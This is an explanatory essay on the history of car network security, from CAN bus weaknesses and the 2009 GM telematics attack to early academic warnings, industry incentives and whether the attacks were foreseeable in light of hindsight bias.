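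Digital tachographs, with a smartcard for each driver, became compulsory in new vehicles in 2005 and 2006. Courts began to receive their digitally signed records as evidence in late 2006, according to *Does Bob Go to Jail?* (Anderson, 2007). By January 2010, more than a third of British trucks had a digital tachograph, and Commercial Motor (2010) reported that the most common way to defeat it was to put a strong magnet beside the sensor in the gearbox. This has the same effect as unscrewing the old sensor, and signing the records doesn't prevent it, because the tachograph signs the false reading.

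The industry used cryptography against opponents it knew, with results that ranged from good to poor. It had even considered that an impostor might phone a car. The telematics unit in the 2009 car shared a 64-bit secret with the call centre, and Checkoway and colleagues tried several times to work out the secret before they gave up and found mistakes in the surrounding code. The designers were presumably thinking of a caller who wanted to unlock the doors, and imagining one who wanted to control the brakes was a further step.

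### Who paid and who lost

The known opponents all left evidence that somebody in the industry or government could count.

| Manipulation | Who gained | Who lost | Evidence of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car theft | Thieves | Owners and insurers | Police reports and insurance claims |
| Engine tuning | Owners | Carmakers | Warranty claims |
| Mileage fraud | Sellers of used cars | Buyers | Service records that didn't match |
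| False driving hours | Drivers and trucking companies | Other road users, honest competitors | Roadside checks and convictions |
| Attack on the brakes over a network | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | None before the experiments |

Anderson later applied economics to such problems in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), arguing that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the cost of failure. His best-known example is the cash machine. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could often blame the customer. American banks spent less on security than European ones but used the money more effectively.

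Carmakers seem to have been readier to protect cars when they bore the losses themselves. Theft mainly cost owners and insurers, so a carmaker had limited reason to spend 50 euros per car on an immobiliser until governments intervened. Carmakers did pay for engines damaged by tuning, and they protected those engines without anyone forcing them to.

Suppliers had even less reason to spend money on security. Carmakers paid them to meet a specification, and checking message lengths carefully took extra time that they weren't paid for. If the flaw came out years later, the carmaker had to explain it to owners, as Fiat Chrysler did for the radio that Harman had made. Customers couldn't reward a more careful company either, because they could look up a car's crash-test rating but found nothing comparable for its software.

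However, the carmaker would have borne much of the loss from an attack on the brakes. American juries can award large damages after a fatal crash, and recalling a million cars is expensive. A carmaker that considered such an attack likely would have had good financial reason to prevent it. I suspect most thought it very unlikely, which is understandable given that the last row of the table was empty.

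Cost explains some of the omissions better than others. At about 150,000 cars a year, spending one dollar more on a better processor for each ECU in the 2009 test car would have added about 4 million dollars a year to the cost of making that model. Wolf and colleagues also mentioned the expense of changing production and servicing so that a company can manage secret keys. But many of the fixes that Checkoway and colleagues recommended would have added almost nothing to the price of a car. They included refusing Bluetooth pairing unless the driver had started it, checking the length of incoming data, and removing file-transfer and remote-login programs that the finished units didn't need. The researchers pointed out that none of these ideas was new.

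### General Motors' repair, 2010 to 2015

The researchers told General Motors about the problem privately and did not name the company in their papers. *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (Cluley, 2015) summarises *Wired*'s later report that General Motors learned of the attack in spring 2010. The company changed the software in later models and tried to block calls from unauthorised numbers, but the researchers found they could still reach vulnerable cars.

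In 2011 the company also worked with the phone carrier Verizon to stop OnStar units from connecting to any internet address except General Motors' own servers, according to Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised*. This was sensible because the attack by phone call relied on a download from the internet, but the block failed for reasons that Softpedia could not explain.

General Motors fixed the older units over the cellular network. Cluley and Softpedia date this to early 2015, while Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* dates a complete fix to late 2014. By either date, the repair took more than four years. General Motors had not designed the cars to receive updates over the network, and Cluley wondered whether the company had itself used a security flaw to install the fix.

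Jeff Massimilla, General Motors' chief product cybersecurity officer, told *Wired* that five years earlier the organisation "was not structured optimally to fully address the concern". His own job did not exist until September 2014, when the company created it along with a single organisation for the security of its vehicles and their connected services (Geier, 2014, *General Motors appoints its first cybersecurity officer*). Massimilla had previously been the company's director of global validation.

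Other organisations were no better prepared. Savage said in UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* that no carmaker considered security a critical function when his team started. The University of Washington's *They were very unsure what to do with us* (2021) reports that NHTSA had no computer security experts but later set up a cybersecurity unit with its own laboratory. These accounts come from the researchers and their universities, which have some interest in making the change look dramatic, but Massimilla's statement is consistent with them.

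The University of Washington's *UW CSE's and UCSD's original car hack "far ahead of its time"* (2015) attributed the delay less to negligence than to the industry being unprepared, and quoted *Wired*'s view that the attack had been unusually advanced. This is a reasonable explanation for a slow start, but a less convincing one for why millions of cars were still vulnerable in 2013 or 2014, when a detailed description of the attack had been public for years.

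Secrecy probably made General Motors' delay easier, because owners didn't know that their cars were affected and so could not press for a recall. Fiat Chrysler, by contrast, announced its recall three days after *Wired* described the attack on the Jeep. Koscher had thought that the industry was not ready to respond quickly to a public announcement, but Softpedia reports that he came to favour publishing because of General Motors' delay. By July 2015 General Motors could respond faster. When a researcher found a flaw in its OnStar iPhone app that month, the company released a correction within a couple of days, although an app is much easier to update than a car.

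## Who warned before 2010, and how foreseeable the attacks were

The attack surprised General Motors in 2010, but people outside the company had already described most of it. By the end of 2008, security researchers had written that one compromised bus endangers all the others in a car, that ECUs act on false messages, and that a wireless link could let an attacker in. They had named discs, diagnostic equipment, Bluetooth and the phone network as ways to load software into a car, and Checkoway and colleagues used those four routes in 2011. They had also tested false messages on parts from a car then on the road. On this evidence the attacks were foreseeable, and carmakers failed to act on what specialists had told them.

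This is a serious objection, but the knowledge was spread over several papers. The strength of the objection depends on what each paper contained, who was likely to read it, and whether a carmaker could still have used it in a 2009 model.

### Telematics as a privacy problem, 2002

In September 2002, Duri, Gruteser and colleagues at IBM presented a design for secure telematics, *Framework for Security and Privacy in Automotive Telematics*, at a workshop on mobile commerce in Atlanta. They expected the car's computer to run an operating system such as QNX, and wanted it to check the signatures on its applications and to encrypt and authenticate its network connections. They also thought applications should not control sensors and actuators directly, partly for safety. A telematics unit built this way would have been much harder to take over than the one in the 2009 test car.

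But their main concern was the driver's data. In their long example, a customer called Jane buys insurance by the mile and picks one of four privacy policies, with a bigger discount the more she lets the insurer see. Their example of an actuator is the navigation display. They worried that telematics companies might lose as much as half the market if drivers distrusted the service, which gave those companies a commercial reason to read the paper. An engineer who followed the paper's advice would have given the brakes some protection, but would not have learned from it that the brakes were at risk.

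Security researchers later cited another article from that year, by Yilin Zhao, on wireless applications in cars. Broggi (2002) introduced it to readers of a computing magazine in *Intelligent Transportation Systems Department*, saying it described the car as a digital platform for entertainment and information. His introduction does not mention attackers.

### Attacks on the buses, 2003 to 2007

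Car security specialists held their first escar (Embedded Security in Cars) workshop in Cologne in 2003. Ulm University's *Co-Organisation of escar Europe 2019 Conference* (2019) gives the attendance in 2019 as just over 300, a record for any escar conference in Europe, Asia or the United States. Earlier meetings were therefore smaller, and most of the car industry's engineers would not have been at them.

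Marko Wolf, André Weimerskirch and Christof Paar presented a study of car buses at the 2004 workshop and published a version as a book chapter in 2006. They described feasible attacks on each common type of bus and proposed cryptography to authenticate the units and their messages. They warned that an attacker who compromises one bus can endanger the whole network, because gateways join the buses. Koscher's team demonstrated this on a real car in 2010. But the 2004 study was an analysis on paper, and a carmaker could reasonably have asked whether its own gateways would let an attacker's messages through.

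The survey that Wolf and colleagues published in 2007 came closest to describing the later attacks. They wrote that most systems in current cars had no protection against manipulation, and that new software might reach an ECU through the diagnostic port, Bluetooth, the phone network, a CD or a USB device. But they didn't expect a stranger to use these routes from a distance. Their table of attackers has four columns:

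| Attacker | Physical access to the car | Technical resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Full | Varied, generally low |
| Mechanic | Full | High |
| Organised crime or competitor | Full | Very high |
| Thief | Limited | Varied |

The table was a fair description of tuners and odometer fraud. But Wolf and colleagues also wrote that vehicles had so far communicated with the outside world "only rarely", although General Motors had by then sold cars with a phone link for eleven years.

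Two of the three authors worked for escrypt, which sold security for embedded computers. This gave them good contacts in the industry, but their warnings may have been easier to discount because they had something to sell. Bosch's subsidiary ETAS bought escrypt in 2012.

### The Lexus virus that did not exist, 2005

The warning that reached most people was a false alarm. In January 2005 a user asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky how to remove a virus that had supposedly spread from a phone to the onboard computers of Lexus and Land Cruiser models. *Viruses coming aboard?*, a short post on Kaspersky's Securelist blog, repeated the question and speculated about the danger. Kaspersky had no infected car and did not know which operating system Toyota used.

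iTnews' *Lexus hits out at car virus claim* reported that the story grew quickly, with a South African company saying, without confirmation, that 150,000 American cars had a virus. Lexus investigated and called the rumour "without foundation". Its cars' navigation system used the company's own operating system, not Symbian, the phone system that the known viruses needed. Kaspersky's David Emm then explained that the user had asked how to cure an infection, not whether one was possible, but he thought the industry should start treating the issue as real.

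Automotive Fleet's *Can a virus hitch a ride in your car*, a summary of a New York Times article from March 2005, gave the answer "not yet". An analyst at Gartner, a technology research firm, called the idea more hype than reality. But he and others named three trends that were making such an attack possible: electronic control of the throttle and other parts, more data coming in from outside, and more connections between the car's electronics. All three were among the main causes of the later vulnerability, and a national newspaper had reported them four years before the 2009 models.

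The Finnish security company F-Secure tested the rumour on a Prius lent by Toyota, which had the same Bluetooth system as the Lexus models. According to Jarno Niemela's *In-depth investigation of the "Cabir-in-Cars" myth* (2005), the team drove the car to an underground site 42 metres below sea level so that the viruses could not reach anybody else's phone. They used two versions of Cabir, a worm that spreads between Symbian phones.

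1. They brought infected phones near the car, both as a passer-by's phone and as the owner's. The car refused the worm's attempts to send itself.
2. They sent an infected file by hand. The car began the transfer but then rejected the file, because it accepted only phone-book entries.
3. They tried other Bluetooth attacks that were publicly known. All the dashboard warning lights came on, the car went dead and the doors would not open.

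The third result recurred every time the team repeated the test, and they began to think about massive recalls. Then it happened with every Bluetooth device switched off, and the cause turned out to be a low battery. Apart from that, the team found only that a corrupted phone name froze the display.

The headline of SC Media's *Test shows cars virus proof* went much too far. F-Secure had shown only that one car resisted attacks written for other devices. Its director of antivirus research, Mikko Hypponen, more carefully told SC Media that no current Bluetooth virus could infect the Toyota. The frozen display deserved more attention because it showed that the software mishandled some unexpected input, though not that an attacker could run a program. Someone writing a new attack would have started with that flaw. In 2011, the researchers got into a different company's car through a mistake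 in how its Bluetooth code handled incoming data.

Toyota took the question seriously enough to lend a car to people who wanted to break into it. The test correctly showed that Cabir, a phone worm that spread over Bluetooth, could not infect the car. Unfortunately, the result probably reassured the industry, because it was easy to mistake for proof that Bluetooth in general was safe.

In February 2005, Schneier (2005) agreed in *Automobile Virus* that the Lexus story was speculation, but wrote that it was "only a matter of time before something like this actually works". Researchers did it in an experiment six years later. Criminals took much longer. Kaspersky (2026) reported in August 2026 what it calls the first documented malware with an infection chain designed for car head units (infotainment systems). The attackers misused the update system of Android units from the company DoFun, mainly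 for advertising fraud.

### Window, warning lights and airbag: the Magdeburg tests

The best evidence before 2010 came from the University of Magdeburg in Germany. Hoppe, Kiltz and Dittmann assembled the wiring and several ECUs of a 2004 model from a large international carmaker and connected a PC to the CAN buses (*Security Threats to Automotive CAN Networks*, 2008).

They first simulated an attack on the driver's window, using software that carmakers themselves use for development. Once the car exceeded 200 km/h, a few lines of hostile code, which could be in any ECU on the comfort bus, repeatedly sent the message that opens the window. The real switch kept signalling that it was not pressed, but the window opened and stayed open until the driver pressed the button to close it. In a student project on the real parts, an attacking device followed every command to open the window with a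 contradictory one, and the window did not move.

When somebody opens the door of a locked car, one ECU flashes the warning lights by sending alternate "on" and "off" commands to another. The researchers sent an extra "off" immediately after every "on". The bulbs then stayed dark most of the time, with an occasional faint glow that people probably wouldn't see through the orange cover. The attack would help a thief, and it could also stop a broken-down car from warning other drivers.

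Thieves steal airbag units to sell them. The researchers removed the control module and had the PC imitate it by replaying answers recorded from a genuine diagnostic session. The workshop's software then showed the module as present, with its part number and no faults. The dashboard warning lamp was harder to fake. The researchers first deleted the airbag from the gateway's list of installed units, but that also stopped the brief light that should appear when the driver switches on the ignition. For the 2008 paper, they found the message that the module regularly sends to the gateway and replayed it to control the lamp as well, so a driver would have seen a normal dashboard in a car without working airbags.

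The tests showed that real ECUs accepted false messages and that an attacker could hide the removal of a safety system. They did not show that anyone could operate the brakes or engine, and they used parts on a bench, not in a moving car. Hoppe and colleagues deliberately left open how an attacker would get onto the bus, but suggested an extra circuit board, the diagnostic port, or a doctored update disc that somebody tricks the owner into using. The disc method is close to the first CD attack of 2011. Their example of a wireless attack used future radio links between cars, and they did not mention telematics units.

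They also proposed some inexpensive remedies. An ECU could watch for messages that carry an identifier only it should send. A detector could also flag a regular message that arrived too often, a method the team had already used successfully against the attack on the warning lights. Neither method needs a change to the CAN standard, but both fail if the attacker has removed or reprogrammed the genuine sender, as in the airbag test.

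The journal version, *Security threats to automotive CAN networks* (Hoppe, Kiltz and Dittmann, 2011), added a fourth test on the central gateway and classified all four attacks by a standard scheme. A successful attack on a gateway matters more than one on a window, but the paper appeared after the experiments on the moving car, so it can't count as an early warning.

The team presented the 2008 paper in September at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, so they were addressing safety engineers as well as security specialists. They had also spoken in November 2007 at a conference in Wolfsburg that Volkswagen organised with the German engineers' association. Judging by its title, that talk covered Trojan horses for the electronic throttle as well as the window attack. At least one large carmaker could therefore have heard about hostile software in a throttle two and a half years before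 the Oakland paper.

A joint group of German carmakers had already written a specification for secure reflashing with digital signatures, mainly to stop tuners and protect the companies' own software. Hoppe and colleagues described it as good work with a narrow scope, since signed firmware doesn't stop an added device from sending false messages.

### Wireless attacks as a future problem, 2008

Ulf Larson and Dennis Nilsson, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, focused on the step that the Magdeburg team left open. In April 2008, their paper *Simulated Attacks on CAN Buses* (Nilsson and Larson, 2008) used the term "vehicle virus" and reported that the network lacked protection against a set of plausible attacks. The same month, in *A Roadmap for Securing Vehicles against Cyber Attacks* (Nilsson and Larson, 2008), they warned a national workshop in Troy, Michigan, close to the headquarters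 of the American car industry, about attacks on a car's "functionality and maneuverability".

*Securing Vehicles against Cyber Attacks* (Larson and Nilsson, May 2008) identified a wireless gateway on the car's network as a possible entry point and discussed five layers of defence, from preventing an attack to recovering from one. It was right about both the route and the danger. But its attacks were simulations, and it described wireless access as an emerging trend that would connect a "previously isolated" network, although General Motors' in-car network had not been isolated since 1996.

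*How to Secure the Connected Car* (Nilsson, 2009), a doctoral thesis, has the same emphasis. Of the 16 papers it lists, five have titles about wireless updates, wireless diagnostics or the wireless networks that would support them, and none has a title about a telematics service that drivers could already buy.

Much other research also concerned future technology, particularly radio links through which cars would warn each other about ice or traffic jams. Wolf and colleagues listed the Car-2-Car Communication Consortium, three other projects and a draft standard on such communication. Volkswagen did not put the technology into its mass-market Golf until 2019. Starting early was sensible because researchers could design security into the system from the start, did not need to extract anyone's secret firmware, and had government funding. But they consequently put a great deal of effort into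 checking messages from other cars, and very little into finding out what an attacker could do by phoning a car already on the road.

In 2007, however, Andrea Barisani and Daniele Bianco showed at a security conference in Vancouver how to send false traffic information to navigation systems by radio. The attack worked on equipment that drivers already had, but it deceived the driver and did not take over the car. In July 2008 BMW, Bosch, Continental and several research institutes started EVITA, a European project to protect the networks inside cars. This was before the American experiments, but too late for a 2009 model.

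### How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

Readers who know about the Jeep attack will find these papers more convincing than readers could have in 2008. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, now called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an 1814 war between British and Gurkha forces and asked them to judge from it how likely each of four possible outcomes had been.

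| Group | Chance of a British victory | Chance of a Gurkha victory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knew no outcome | 34% | 21% |
| Read that the British had won | 57% | 14% |
| Read that the Gurkhas had won | 30% | 38% |

Everyone had the same evidence about the war, but people rated an outcome much more likely if they believed it had happened. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated its likelihood too high, so trying to ignore the outcome does not remove the bias.

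The effect also changes how people judge precautions. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), asked one group whether a city should pay for protection against a possible flood, and 24 percent said yes. Another group learned that the flood had happened, and 57 percent of them considered the city negligent for not paying. An engineer who left a message length unchecked in 2006 faces a similar judgement.

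Chris Preuss, who became president of OnStar in 2010, told WardsAuto, "Wherever there is a computer, there is a threat." This sounds obvious and was just as true in 1996, but an engineer can't use it to decide which of a car's 40 computers to protect first, or how much to spend.

Predictions from the time are a better guide than hindsight to how foreseeable the attacks were, and they disagreed. Schneier thought a working attack was coming, Gartner's analyst thought the talk was mostly hype, and Hypponen expected the Prius to get infected and was wrong. Even in 2009, Koscher's team, who were specialists trying to break in, were surprised at how easy it was, so it is hard to blame a brake engineer for underestimating the weakness of the car's network in 2006.

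### Turner's ignored signals

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into disasters. In a 1976 article and his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that disasters usually follow an incubation period, often of years, in which events that contradict the accepted view of the danger build up and nobody acts on them. One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. Residents and local officials had complained about the heaps for years.

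Turner found that organisations tended to dismiss complaints from outsiders. They also concentrated on a well-defined problem, which he called a decoy, that distracted them from a more dangerous one. Both ideas partly fit the car industry. When carmakers considered security, they focused mostly on theft, tuning and mileage fraud, which were real problems with known opponents. Radio between cars may have been a decoy for researchers. There is less evidence that carmakers dismissed outsiders before 2010, since Toyota lent F-Secure a car and Volkswagen helped to organise a conference on car security.

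Turner started from disasters and looked back for signals, so he did not count signals that no disaster followed. Suppose a carmaker receives 200 warnings about different dangers in ten years, and ten disasters happen, nine of which someone had warned about. Investigators would later find that people foresaw 90 percent of the disasters, but only 4.5 percent of the warnings came true, and managers had to judge beforehand which ones those would be. Turner can therefore be right that signals usually exist, and Fischhoff that they are usually hard to pick out in advance.

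That excuses a manager only if there is no cheap way to check the warning. Some warnings are very expensive to test, such as one about a possible flaw that appears once in a billion hours. The Magdeburg group tested theirs with a PC, a bus adapter and a set of parts, and gave some of the work to students. A carmaker already had the equipment and the specifications, and could have found out in a few weeks whether its brakes accepted false messages. Finding a way in through the telematics unit would have taken longer, but a company with thousands of engineers could have afforded a small team for a year.

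### What people could have known in 1986, 1996 and 2006

"Nobody foresaw it" can mean that nobody could have known, that specialists knew but car designers did not, or that designers could have known but had no reason to act. The correct reading depends on the year.

| Claim | 1986 | 1996 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody could have known | True of the danger, not of the weakness | Doubtful for the phone link, plausible for the brakes | False |
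| Specialists knew, designers did not | Little sign of either | Little sign of it | Largely true |
| Designers could have known but had no reason to act | True | Mostly true | True for the throttle, weak for the telematics unit |

When Bosch presented CAN in 1986, any engineer who understood the design could have worked out that one unit can imitate another. But the bus had no outside connection. To foresee the danger, an engineer would have had to predict that carmakers would put a phone on the network and still be using the same bus 20 years later, which is unreasonable to expect.

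It is harder to judge how foreseeable the attacks were in 1996, when the first OnStar units appeared, because the earliest warning described here dates from 2002. People had been breaking into computers through their modems since at least the early 1980s, and the Morris worm had shown that an overlong message could let an attacker take control of a computer. Somebody designing a car that answers phone calls could therefore have considered that an attacker might call it. However, the first OnStar units did not control the engine, so the likely harm was an unlocked door, and a thief could already unlock one with a piece of wire. The risk needed reassessing later, as General Motors added features one by one.

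By 2006 an engineer could have known of the risk. The 2004 bus study was in print, escar had met several times, and newspapers had reported on car viruses. A carmaker that takes three or four years to develop a model would have been working on its 2009 cars at about this time, so the early warnings could have influenced them. The 2008 warnings came too late to change those cars much, since many 2009 models were on sale by the time Hoppe spoke at SAFECOMP.

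It is less certain that the designers knew. An engineer who wrote brake software had little reason to attend a workshop on cryptography, and the specialists mostly wrote about thieves, tuners and future radio links. Even an engineer who read Wolf and colleagues closely would have found no remote attacker in their table. The specialists of 2006 understood the parts of the attack much better than the whole. They knew that the bus accepted messages from any sender and that new links were arriving, but most had not looked at the phone link that was already there.

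Engineers responsible for the telematics unit had the weakest excuse. They had built in an identity check for callers, which shows that they already expected strangers to call the unit. By 2006, developers of other software routinely tested such checks with wrong replies and overlong messages. The same tests would have exposed some of the mistakes that Checkoway and colleagues exploited, even if the engineers had not read any of these papers or foreseen an attack on the brakes.
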